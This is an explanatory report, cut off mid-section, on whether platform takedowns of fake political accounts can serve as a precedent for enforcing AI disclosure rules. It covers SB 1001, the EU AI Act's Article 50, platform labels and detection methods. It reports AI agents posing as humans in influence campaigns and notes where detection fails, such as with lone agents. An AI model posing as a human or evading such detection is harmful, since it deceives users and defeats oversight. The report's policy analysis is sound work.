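# Platform suspension of fake political accounts as a precedent for enforcing AI disclosure rules on social networks

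## Fake accounts, AI agents and the case for comparing them

Since at least 2017, social networks have suspended, or disabled, fake political accounts for breaking their rules. Several laws and platform policies now also contain disclosure rules, which require an automated or AI-run account, or the person behind it, to state what the account is. The suspensions are a natural place to look for evidence on whether disclosure rules can be enforced, because both require finding accounts whose operators may not want to be found.

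An inauthentic account misleads others about who runs it or why. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes accounts run from Iran that posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates to reach people in Nigeria and South Africa. The operators used photographs of local people as profile pictures.

Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour when several such accounts work together and hide that they share an operator or a purpose. Stanford's Internet Observatory, a research group, used Twitter data to describe about 8,500 accounts that worked together to praise Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and attack his opponents. A takedown is the removal of a whole group of linked accounts, often with a public announcement. In June 2020, for instance, Twitter announced the takedown of 23,750 accounts that it attributed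 to China.

On an AI agent account, an AI system decides what to post or whom to answer, with little or no human review. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) recounts an interview in which the co-founder of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, said it bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. About 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the agents used them to comment on other people's posts. The company calls this defensive research, but US officials described it as an influence campaign around the Israeli election. An AI persona account differs because a human may still do the posting. Meta found a probable example in "Ani", a 25-year-old with ties to Berlin and Yerevan, whom a Russian organisation apparently invented to appeal to Armenians in Germany.

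### A short history of takedowns

The practice of suspending fake political accounts grew out of the 2016 US presidential election. On 6 September 2017 Facebook announced that an operation probably based in Russia had spent $100,000 on divisive advertisements over two years. Facebook had suspended 470 accounts and pages that many of the advertisements promoted, according to Fortune's *Facebook Says Russia-Based Operation Likely Spent Big on Divisive Ads* (2017). The operator was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with government connections. After weeks of criticism over Facebook's secrecy, Congress received more than 3,000 of the advertisements, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government-connected Internet Research Agency runs extensive social media influence campaign*.

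Twitter (2018) published its own count the following January. It had linked 3,841 accounts to the Internet Research Agency and had suspended the latest batch mainly for spam rather than for pretending to be American. Twitter later concluded that 228 accounts it had tied to Russia more probably belonged to an operation in Venezuela.

In July 2018 Facebook removed a set of pages for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" while admitting that it did not know who was behind them, according to MPR News' *Facebook says it removed pages involved in deceptive political influence campaign* (2018). The company could therefore act on how a group of accounts behaved without knowing who ran them. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), Facebook explained how the policy applied to domestic campaigns with no government behind them and promised regular reports. Meta's list of disclosures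 shows monthly reports from March 2020 and quarterly ones from April 2022.

Twitter also published its takedowns of state-linked networks in these years. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol, 2024) found that between 2018 and 2022 Twitter acted against state-linked operations from 22 countries and Meta against operations from 48. The gap is weak evidence of a difference in activity on the two services, because each company could choose when, where and whom to target.

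The retreat began in 2022, when Twitter issued its last report on state-linked operations just before Elon Musk bought the company. A couple of months later, Musk laid off the team that investigated misinformation campaigns. Meta kept reporting, but less often. It announced a change of format after its May 2025 report, published the next one in December, and has reported twice a year since then. The US government was meanwhile cutting back its own work on exposing influence campaigns, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

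Announcements picked up again in 2026, with AI now at their centre. Meta said in its first report of the year that it had removed about 300 Iran-linked accounts and pages, The Record reported. Its August report covered operations from Russia, Iran, Israel and elsewhere, and brought the totals since 2017 to 135 countries targeted and 81 countries of origin. In a New York Times investigation published in September, which ChinaTechNews.com carried as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers said that hundreds of AI agents had opened networks of fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The officials called this one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign, though the results were crude.

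AI developers, the companies that make or serve the models, now publish their own announcements of operations they have disrupted. Bezhan reported one such case for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank.

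### Automation, AI authorship and deception

News coverage of these cases tends to conflate three properties, any of which can occur alone. An account is automated if software posts without a person approving each post. It has AI authorship if a model wrote the text or made the pictures. It deceives about identity if it gives a false impression of who is behind it.

| Account | Automated | AI authorship | Deceives about identity |
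|---|---|---|---|
| An app posts daily prayers to its user's own, openly named account | Yes | No | No |
| A councillor has a chatbot draft her posts and publishes them under her own name | No | Yes | No |
| An employee of the Internet Research Agency types posts as an invented American | No | No | Yes |
| An AI agent posts as an invented American | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent posts under a profile that says "AI agent" | Yes | Yes | No |
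| An AI agent posts under a neutral name, with no label | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Twitter distinguished between some of these as early as 2018. It counted the Internet Research Agency accounts separately from 50,258 automated accounts with Russian links that had tweeted about the election.

The last row of the table is the hard case, and disclosure rules exist largely because of it. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps show why. It assesses whether a campaign distorts content, whether it distorts the actors, whether its accounts coordinate, and whether all this happens covertly, without disclosure that would let users put it in context. Distortion of actors includes misleading people about a user's "autonomy", and the test is whether the account behaves as one would expect of an independent human. By that test, an unlabelled agent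 that passes for a person already counts as a distortion of actors, whatever name it uses.

Yet Malkamäki and colleagues also defend anonymity. In their view, a dissident who hides her name under a totalitarian regime misrepresents nothing unless she pretends to be someone she is not. The operator of a neutral, unlabelled AI agent could similarly argue that the account never claimed to be human and that readers merely assumed it was. A disclosure rule avoids this dispute by making it a breach to leave the agent unlabelled.

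### The argument by precedent

Someone who hopes to enforce disclosure rules can argue that platforms should be able to find undisclosed AI agents by methods similar to those they use for fake accounts. On this argument, the operator hides what is behind the account in both cases, but platforms have still learned to find fake accounts, largely without judging what the posts say.

The best support for this comes from Meta's August report, in which every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour used generative AI in some form, from profile photographs to automated production of text and video. Meta still identified the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts. If detection had depended on clumsy prose or stolen photographs, AI would have made it ineffective by now. Some of the older signals also seem well suited to detecting AI agents. In 2018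 Twitter was looking for near-instant replies and non-random tweet timing, and a careless agent would show both.

Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the New York Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". Meta's evidence also has a more basic problem, which is that it covers only the networks Meta caught. Takedown reports can't show how many networks escaped detection. To measure how often fake accounts are missed, somebody has to plant some and see how many survive.

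It is also unclear how many AI agent accounts the record contains. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI at scale, and warned that the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite". Most of the activity it has caught seems to come from people using AI as a tool, with some automated commenting. Success against that activity is weaker evidence about accounts that an AI runs from start to finish.

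### Where the comparison strains

Platforms suspend fake accounts on different grounds from those that would apply to a breach of AI disclosure rules. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy behind most of its takedowns, covers networks of accounts under common control that deceive the company or its users, or that evade its rules. In the stricter category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Neither definition mentions automation or AI. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said, in an article that CSET summarised, that the violation is the deceptive use of fake accounts, whatever the content.

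A single AI agent might answer questions about train times without using a real person's name or photo, belonging to a network or doing any evident harm. If a disclosure rule covers it, it breaks the rule just by not disclosing that it is an AI. Investigators would also have much less to work with, because many of the best signals in takedowns come from what accounts have in common, and this account has no related accounts to compare it with.

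Takedowns and disclosure rules also require proof of different facts. For a takedown, the platform has to show that accounts are linked and deceptive. Under a disclosure rule, somebody has to show that software, or an AI, is in control, and even well-placed observers can disagree about that. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) described 35 Iran-linked accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, with about 79,400 followers for their meme accounts on Instagram. Meta said the operators had used AI to make some of the content. The officials who spoke to the New York Times said AI agents had generated the accounts, though they were almost certainly describing the same campaign, since the memes and the number of followers matched. The discrepancy hardly matters for a takedown, because the accounts were deceptive either way, but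 it could decide the case under a disclosure rule that covers AI-run accounts and exempts AI-assisted ones.

Scale is another problem. Meta has disrupted hundreds of coordinated operations since 2017, many after lengthy investigation, and it could choose where to look. A disclosure rule applies to every account within its terms, including a great many that no threat investigator would ever investigate.

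Some of the differences make disclosure easier to enforce. Depending on its wording, a disclosure rule may not require anyone to prove an intent to deceive or link the operator to a foreign government. The remedy can be as mild as a label. The owner of the train-times agent loses little by adding one, whereas a label would defeat the purpose of a covert propaganda account. Many operators might comply if the platform simply asked them when they opened the account. Takedowns offer little evidence about operators who would comply, because the operators they targeted had strong reasons to hide and often came back. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, went quiet on Meta's services in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary. The precedent is therefore more informative about hostile operators, who would ignore a disclosure rule anyway, than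 about careless or indifferent ones, who may turn out to be the majority.

### The steps of enforcement

Enforcing any rule takes five things, and if any one of them fails, the rule has no effect in practice.

1. A rule that covers the account. Takedown policies cover deceptive networks. Disclosure rules vary in whether the duty falls on the account's operator, the platform or the AI developer.
2. A way to notice a breach. Platforms see logins, devices and the timing of posts; outsiders see mostly what an account publishes. A missing label is easy to see, but it means nothing until someone suspects that the account needed one.
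3. Proof. A platform that suspends an account has only to satisfy itself, and Twitter could suspend accounts for spam while it was wrong about which country they came from. A regulator who wants to fine an operator would need evidence that a court can examine, and would need to know who the operator is.
4. A sanction that changes something. Suspension costs an operator little if replacement accounts are cheap. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and it believes the makers were probably ageing them for later use.
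5. Someone both willing and entitled to apply the sanction. An AI developer can cut off a customer, but it has no such power over an open model running on private hardware, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out to the New York Times. Platforms can suspend any account under their own terms of service, and for them the doubt is about willingness. Twitter was just as entitled to take down a state-backed network after the layoffs as before them.

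## What disclosure rules require, and of whom

California has had a disclosure rule for bots since July 2019, and the European Union has had a broader one for AI systems since August 2026. Late that summer, Meta announced that it would reduce the reach of some unlabeled AI persona accounts. These rules require disclosure from different people and in different circumstances, so an account can break the European rule while complying with the Californian one.

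### California's bot law

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's law, SB 1001, after the 2016 US elections. Its legislative history suggests that the law targeted deceptive use of bots in commerce and politics, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The law defines a bot as an automated online account on which all or "substantially all" of the activity is "not the result of a person", according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*. An account run by a language model qualifies, as does one run by a script that posts slogans on a timer. A spam account on Twitter would also qualify, as Akin Gump noted in *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). Someone who pastes a chatbot's replies into her own account by hand probably isn't using a bot, since a person makes every post. An account that mixes automated and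 human posts is hard to classify because the law gives no figure for "substantially all", so an operator who writes a fifth of the posts himself could argue that his account isn't a bot.

The account doesn't have to look human. In *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to widen the law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the existing definition as covering accounts "designed to mimic or behave like" a person's, but the code contains no such condition.

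Using an undisclosed bot is not an offence in itself. A person breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

- using a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California
- intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
- doing so in order to deceive the person, knowingly, about the content of the communication
- aiming by this to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

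The condition about content is easy to overlook. Suppose a bot poses as a nurse and lists a candidate's real votes on hospital funding. It misleads people about what it is, but its operator could argue that everything in the message was true. If the bot adds that it has watched patients die because of those votes, the content is false as well. An article in the National Law Review recommends more simply that a bot that encourages Californians to vote for a candidate should disclose that it is a bot. That is prudent for an operator who wants to avoid a lawsuit, but anyone who sued over an undisclosed bot would still have to prove the other conditions, including deception about content.

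The law covers only attempts to influence sales or election votes, which leaves out much political argument. A bot can argue about a war, a court ruling or a bill before Congress without breaching the law, unless someone can show that its operator was trying to affect an election. Stricke (2020), in *People v. Robots*, concluded that claims were most likely to succeed in commercial cases, although a wilful attempt to undermine an election might also be worth pursuing. He also thought the law needed a clearer enforcement provision.

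Disclosing the bot is a defence to liability if the notice is clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed" to inform the people the bot deals with. The law doesn't prescribe the notice's wording or placement. It applies only to communication with people in California, but Perkins Coie points out that an operator often can't tell where someone is. The safe course is therefore to disclose to everyone.

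The law also defines an "online platform" as a public-facing site or app with at least 10 million unique monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year. The ban applies to bots "online", a term with no minimum size, so it covers a bot on a small forum too. Under a separate clause, the law imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms, so Facebook and X don't have to look for undisclosed bots, label them or remove them. A smaller network lacks this express protection but hardly needs it, because the ban applies only to whoever uses the bot.

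### The attempt to widen it

In February 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have removed most of these limits. According to the history in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), the March version placed the duty on the bot itself, but the final version, in April, moved it to the person who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. That person would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed that it was a bot in its first communication with someone, answered truthfully if anyone asked, and didn't otherwise try to mislead people about its identity.

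Under the proposal, a prosecutor would have needed to show that an account met the new definition of a bot and had failed to disclose that it was one. The proposal did not require intent or mention sales or votes. The remedy was an injunction or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

The new definition covered applications as well as accounts, but only if a reasonable person could take them for human and substantially all of their activity was generative AI output. The definition would have settled the argument over whether an agent's posts "result from" the person who instructed it. It would also have excluded simple scripted bots, including many of the kind that worried legislators in 2018.

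AB 410 would have repealed the clause that protects platforms, and one supporter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, welcomed this as an end to their exemption. The Assembly committee interpreted the change more narrowly, as requiring platforms to disclose the bots they themselves used to communicate with people. The bill did not require them to search for bots run by others.

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2. Microsoft supported it, and the only listed opponent, Oakland Privacy, withdrew its opposition at a hearing in April. Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the bill could impose unknown but potentially significant costs on the courts. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and neither CalMatters nor LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists any later action. The 2018 text, which has the more demanding standard of proof, therefore still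 applies in California.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European rule places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. On a social network, the provider will often be an AI developer and the deployer will be the account's operator. An operator that builds its own agent is both a provider and a deployer.

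Article 50 contains four duties, two for providers and two for deployers, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. One of them concerns emotion recognition and biometric categorisation and has little bearing on fake accounts. The others do:

- **Interaction, Article 50(1).** Providers must design a system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
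- **Marking, Article 50(2).** Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read and detect.
- **Labelling, Article 50(4).** Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

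These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest account of how the duties apply to social networks. The Commission approved their content on 20 July and left formal adoption until all the translations were available. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the duties.

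The Commission lists "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems that must disclose themselves. One message and one reply count as an interaction, even if the AI starts the exchange, so an agent that answers one stranger's post is interacting with a person. The duty doesn't apply if a human properly reviews the AI's text and sends it as the main participant in the conversation, but it still applies if a human merely could step in. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI ones need disclosure. The European rule therefore suits mixed accounts better than California's, which applies to the account as a whole.

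Providers can't foresee every person an agent will encounter, so the Commission says they should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with someone. It adds that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. For influence operations, this second disclosure could matter more because it would expose the sponsor. But its legal basis is weaker, since the Commission's own summary of Article 50(1) mentions only a duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. A court might decline to read a duty to name the client into the article.

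Under the Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice or AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is. A notice only in the terms and conditions is insufficient, as is an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". The guidelines don't specify whether a line in an account's profile is enough. Someone who encounters the agent in the middle of a thread may never open the profile, so a badge beside the name on every reply would be much safer.

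A regulator would need to show that an AI system was interacting directly with people and that its design didn't inform them they were dealing with AI. The regulator wouldn't have to prove an intent to deceive. A provider that says the use of AI was obvious has to demonstrate it, and the Commission would accept that argument only where an average member of the audience has "almost no doubt left".

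The provider can be harder to identify. Article 50 applies to AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover the general-purpose models inside them, although the Commission encourages model developers to help. If IntelEye's DeepSeek-based agents had addressed people in the EU, IntelEye would seem to be their provider, while DeepSeek would have no Article 50 duty merely for having made the model. But IntelEye fits the definition awkwardly, because a provider puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark" and a covert operator avoids doing so.

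Private individuals have a wide exemption from the deployer's duties. The Commission's examples of exempt personal use include making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. The exemption doesn't cover providers, so a hobbyist who builds an agent at home may have a provider's duties, while one who runs a ready-made agent for fun has no duties under Article 50.

Platforms are mostly outside the article as well. A platform that only carries other people's AI content is not a deployer, and the Commission "strongly" encourages it, but does not require it, to preserve labels and help users recognise such content. Other EU law, including the Digital Services Act, may require more. The position changes when a platform creates its own AI characters. In *Filling social media with indistinguishable AI-bots is illegal with EU AI Act*, Olejnik argued that Meta couldn't lawfully fill its networks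 with AI accounts that pass for human. The guidelines support this argument, since Meta would then be the provider.

### Likes, shares and other actions

AI agent accounts can like, share and follow as well as write posts, and thousands of agents doing this can make an opinion look popular. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) before the EU had settled its guidance, argues that the article probably requires labels on agents' web requests and browser actions. Article 50 covers AI outputs, and an action is plausibly an output. Labels would serve the article's purpose, because people could otherwise mistake synthetic likes for human opinion, and they would be feasible, because metadata could carry them.

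The Commission instead reads Article 50(2) as requiring a mark on an agent's output if it is generated text, image, audio or video that people can perceive. It says actions that aren't meant for people to perceive directly, such as "a web request or browser action", don't need one.

This test clearly covers the text of an agent's post. A like is less clear, because the agent sends it as a web request but people then see it as a name or a number under a post. GovAI could fairly argue that synthetic likes are meant to be seen, but that argument would be hard to win because the guidelines' list of four kinds of content is exhaustive and the Commission excludes very short outputs, such as single words or short sequences of symbols. A share without a comment probably isn't covered either, because the Commission exempts output that merely reproduces existing content.

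The remaining duty is to disclose an interaction. The Commission says an interaction can consist of actions but must have a "genuine conversational or responsive character". A like in response to somebody's post might just qualify. An account that only adds to the like count on popular posts almost certainly wouldn't, though it could still be useful to an influence operation.

The code of practice that accompanies the article is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), so it can't create a duty that the article lacks. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the code calls for several layers of machine-readable marking on outputs and for labels on deepfakes and certain text.

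GovAI wanted people to be able to verify who had issued a label and whether anyone had tampered with it. The European Commission now gives as an example of good disclosure an agent that reveals its AI identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and it suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets for this. GovAI also conceded that labelling everything might achieve little if users ignore the labels or if most online content comes from AI.

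### Platform labels

Platforms can label a piece of content or the account that posts it. A content label marks a particular item, such as a video, as made by a model. An account label applies to everything the account does, but what it discloses varies by platform.

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, lets account owners mark an account as automated, and each server decides whether to require this. Twitter's developer policy required bots that used its programming interface to identify themselves as bots and state who was responsible for them. In 2022 the company added a label that names the human-run account behind an automated one. Its automation rules also restricted unsolicited automated replies. X inherited these rules and the label when Musk bought the company. TikTok's rule covers content rather than accounts, and since 2023 has required creators to label realistic AI-generated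 images, audio and video.

Instagram's account label depends on who appears on the profile, regardless of whether software or a human runs it. The label began as an optional "AI creator" tag, which Social Media Today described as a way for regular users of AI tools to disclose that use. In August 2026 Instagram renamed it "AI-generated profile" and narrowed it to accounts that feature an AI-generated person. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) noted that the old wording could suggest a real human who used AI. Accounts that constantly publish AI content don't need the new label if they don't centre on an AI-generated person, and neither do people who use AI as a creative tool.

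Instagram said it would notify the owners of profiles it detects without the label, and that they could check whether they had lost eligibility for recommendations, Net Influencer reported. Owners can regain eligibility by adding the label, and those who add it voluntarily lose no reach. The company made the label available first and planned to start detection over the following weeks, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*.

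The content rules became stricter in December. Until then, Meta's help page required labels on realistic AI video and audio but not on images. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos if their creators hadn't labelled them. Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" and offered a review.

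Facebook introduced a similar limit on the same day and went further. Hutchinson (2026) explained in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts will face restrictions on their whole profile or Page. Facebook also renamed its account label "AI-generated Page" and said it would limit the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without that label.

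All of these penalties are forms of demotion, which is much milder than suspension. A demoted account stays online and visible to its followers, but the platform stops recommending its posts to non-followers. KNTS, in *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles*, called the Instagram measure a recommendation penalty and not a ban on virtual influencers. Demotion has advantages as a penalty for a missing label. An account flagged by mistake loses some reach until a review, and a careless owner can fix the problem in a minute. Influencers who depend on strangers finding them in Reels have good reason to comply.

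The same penalty would do little to an agent that replies under other people's popular posts, because those posts already have an audience and the agent hardly needs recommendations. A hostile operator who receives a notice also learns which accounts the platform has detected. The system still depends on detection or honesty, as TechSpot observed, because people can remove the technical markers that Meta looks for.

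### One agent under every rule

Suppose a campaign group runs an AI agent account under the name "Laura Bennett". The agent finds posts about immigration and housing and argues with the people who wrote them, some of whom live in California and some in France. Nobody at the group reads the replies before they go out. The profile picture is a landscape, the posts are all text, and the account sells nothing.

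| Rule | Who has the duty | Penalty | Does it cover "Laura Bennett"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | Person using the bot | Legal liability | Only if the group deceives people about content to influence an election |
| AB 410 (not enacted) | Person using the bot | $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| Article 50(1), interaction | Provider | Fine | Yes |
| Article 50(2), marking | Provider | Fine | Yes, but readers needn't see the mark |
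| Article 50(4), public-interest text | Deployer | Fine | Arguable |
| Meta's account labels | Account owner | Demotion | No, unless the profile features an AI-generated person |
| Meta's and TikTok's content labels | Creator | Demotion on Meta | No, because the posts are text |
| Automation rules X inherited | Account owner | Up to suspension | Yes |
| Mastodon's tick-box | Account owner | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |

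In California, whether the group has broken the law could change from week to week, because a prosecutor has to prove what the group was trying to achieve, not only that the account is artificial. The human name is good evidence that the group meant to mislead people about what the account is. If the agent writes "I've been priced out of Fresno" shortly before a ballot on rent control, and urges people to vote for it, the case against the group is reasonably strong. If the agent quotes accurate rent figures in a year without an election, there is probably no breach.

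In France, the group's duties depend on whether it rented or built the agent. If it rented a finished product, the vendor is the provider and must have designed the agent to disclose that it is an AI, whatever the customer prefers. The group's only likely duty is then to label text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Immigration is certainly such a matter, and the editorial exception can't apply without human review. The group could still argue that the agent was quarrelling with individuals rather than informing the public. If the group built the agent itself, it also has the provider's duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker.

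Meta's labelling rules do not cover the account, whose profile picture is a landscape. An AI-generated portrait presented as Laura would bring it under the profile label, even though the replies would be identical. Meta could still act on other grounds. For example, if the group ran fifty such accounts, they could amount to inauthentic behaviour under the policy Meta uses for takedowns, and Meta could remove them.

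The group could comply easily. A badge beside the account's name on every reply, reading "AI agent run by [group's name]", should give it a defence in California and satisfy the Commission's view of what an agent must disclose. It would also meet Twitter's old requirement that a bot identify itself and whoever is responsible for it. The provider would still have to add the machine-readable mark separately, which is difficult because a short plain-text reply has no file to carry metadata.

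## How platforms find and suspend fake accounts

If the group behind "Laura Bennett" left its agent unlabelled, someone would have to notice the account before a platform could enforce a disclosure rule against it. Platforms already have a process for finding fake accounts. Software checks an account when someone opens it, scores its behaviour and compares it with other accounts. Investigators examine suspicious groups of accounts. The platform may then ask the owner to prove that a person runs the account, suspend it and watch for replacement accounts. Platforms often skip steps or change their order. They keep most of the details secret, but academic studies of public posts fill some of the gaps.

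### Registration

When someone opens an account, the platform has only a phone number or email address, a device, an internet connection and a time to judge it by, because the account has not done anything yet. The most useful warning sign is repetition, such as one phone opening account after account. Google's help page *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* says that people may have to switch devices if theirs has already handled too many verifications.

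*Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* (Bellutta and Carley, 2023) cites practices at two social networks. Twitter said in 2018 that it considered whether "the same person signs up for multiple accounts simultaneously" when ranking posts. Facebook said in 2021 that its automated systems blocked millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes of their creation. Neither company explained how its system worked.

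These checks do little against an operator who buys accounts that someone else opened earlier. IntelEye got its accounts that way, and the dormant accounts that Meta traced to Pakistan may have been intended for sale to such buyers.

### Bursts of new accounts

Bellutta and Carley tested whether account creation dates could give early warning of a campaign. They collected more than 541 million tweets about US politics, posted between December 2019 and February 2021, and counted how many of the 21 million accounts that posted them had joined Twitter on each day of the previous ten years. They then looked for bursts, meaning days with unusually many new accounts.

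The threshold for what counted as unusual on a given day was the average of the 54 days that fell between four and thirty days before or after it, multiplied by a factor that depended on *p*, the accepted rate of false alarms. In the standard version of the method, the factor is 54 × (*p*^(−1/54) − 1).

| *p* | New accounts needed, relative to the nearby average | Bursts found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.40 times | 51 |
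| 0.30 | 1.22 times | 112 |
| 0.35 | 1.06 times | 669 |

At the middle setting, accounts that began in a burst talked to more similar sets of people, used more similar hashtags and agreed more about mail-in voting and masks. They were also more likely to be bots and to share links to low-credibility sites.

Bellutta and Carley report most of these effects in standard deviations, which makes them look larger than they are. On an average day, about 15.2% of new accounts later scored as probable bots, and a burst raised that share by 1.6 percentage points. Roughly five in six accounts from a burst therefore did not score as probable bots. The share that linked to low-credibility sites rose by about 0.4 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Many bursts also had innocent causes. Ten of the 51 largest came in the days after the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, when people had a lot to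 discuss.

As Bellutta and Carley say, a platform couldn't fairly suspend accounts just because they were created in a burst. In *Account Creation Bursts Suggest Influence Campaign Coordination*, a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, Bellutta (2023) proposes that platforms temporarily recommend such accounts less while they gather more evidence. Platforms could start doing this before the accounts had posted anything.

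The study doesn't show how well an early warning would work in practice. Its threshold for each day depends on data from the month that followed, so a live system would need a different calculation. The data also leave out accounts that Twitter suspended before they could tweet about the election. An account's creation date never changes, so a burst of account creation can still be evidence against accounts that operators stored for years before using, but it can't help detect an operator who opens a single account on an ordinary day.

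### Scoring one account's behaviour

Once an account is active, software can estimate how likely it is to be a bot. Bellutta and Carley used a program called BotHunter, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include the account's friend and follower counts and the content and timing of its tweets. The researchers counted an account as a bot only if BotHunter put the probability at 70% or more.

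In data about a 2017 attack on the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Lab, the detection program BotHunter would have scored a random bot higher than a random genuine account 99.4% of the time. But those bots predated modern language models. An AI agent that responds to what people have said gives a detection program much less evidence in its text, though its timing and followers may still look odd.

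Sometimes the text of a post gives an account away. In January 2024 some accounts on X posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, according to ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots*. Such a message is excellent evidence that a model wrote the post, but weaker evidence that the account is automated, because a careless person could have pasted it in.

Platforms have an advantage over outside researchers because they can see how a post reached them. On 23 February 2026, X restricted replies sent through its official programming interface. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), software could reply to a post only if the post's author had mentioned the software's account or quoted one of that account's posts. IT Voice also described a measure called "human-tap" detection, which, judging by its name, looks for signs that a person is touching the screen. X's head of product, Nikita Bier,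 told developers to stop unofficial experiments with bots and use the official interface.

Together, these measures could let X act without deciding whether a machine wrote a reply. If "Laura Bennett" answers a stranger uninvited and no person approves the reply, the software must be posting by a route that X doesn't allow. X can act on that violation regardless of the reply's content. However, this is only evidence of automation, and a simple script would produce the same evidence.

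### Comparing accounts

Comparing accounts often reveals signs of fakery that one account's behaviour doesn't show. A common method measures how similar two accounts are, for instance in the links they share. The score is the number of links that both accounts shared, divided by the number of different links that either shared.

Suppose two accounts have each shared ten links, and eight of them are the same. Together they have shared 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 different links, so their score is 8/12, or 0.67. Two unrelated accounts that have also shared ten links each, but have only one in common, have shared 19 different links, so their score is 1/19, or 0.05.

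A high score is stronger evidence of coordination if the links are obscure. Thousands of strangers may share the same front-page story on the same morning, but few would independently share the same eight pages from a website with forty readers.

Software can calculate this score for every pair of accounts and draw a network that joins the most similar ones. Bellutta and Carley credit Pacheco and colleagues with a general version of this method, which also works with hashtags or images. A clustering program then picks out groups of accounts that all resemble one another. Magelinski and colleagues extended the method by combining several kinds of similarity, so a group that shares few links might still stand out for its hashtags.

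A group of similar accounts is stronger evidence than a pair, because two unrelated accounts can match by accident. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a billion had a high similarity score, there would still be 500 false matches. Fifty unrelated accounts are far less likely to all resemble one another.

The number of pairs a platform can compare also grows much faster than the number of accounts. Two accounts form one pair, but fifty form 1,225. Each pair is another chance for the platform to notice a link the operator didn't intend.

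A larger group also gives an operator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each account has a 2% chance of being exposed in a given month. A lone account would probably last for years. With fifty accounts, the chance that at least one is exposed in the first month is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, if the mistakes are independent. Once investigators have one account, they can look for others that share its device, creation date or pattern of activity. None of this helps them find a fake account that operates alone, such as "Laura Bennett", because it has no related accounts.

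Similarity can also produce false positives. Members of a trade union who all share the links in its weekly newsletter could easily score 0.67, even though they are coordinating openly.

### When the wording varies

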